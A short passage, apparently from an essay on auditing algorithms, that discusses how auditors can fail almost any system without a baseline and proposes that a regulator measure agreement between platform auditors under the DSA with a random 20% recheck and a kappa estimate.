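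The opposite danger is that an auditor can fail almost any system. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, observes that auditors can almost always find some metric that suggests a problem, and it recommends comparing results with a convincing baseline. For the bank's notices, the baseline could be how many applicants understand the refusal letters that its loan officers used to write by hand.

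A regulator could measure agreement between platform auditors without waiting for academics. The 23 services in the second DSA round had perhaps 1,600 obligations in total, if the others had about as many each as Google's. A second firm could recheck a random 20% of these, the same share as in Gujarat, without seeing the first firm's conclusions. The resulting 320 or so pairs of verdicts would give a margin of error of roughly 0.16 around a kappa of 0.14, enough to tell poor agreement from good. The second firm would have to gather its own evidence instead of reading the same documents from the platform.
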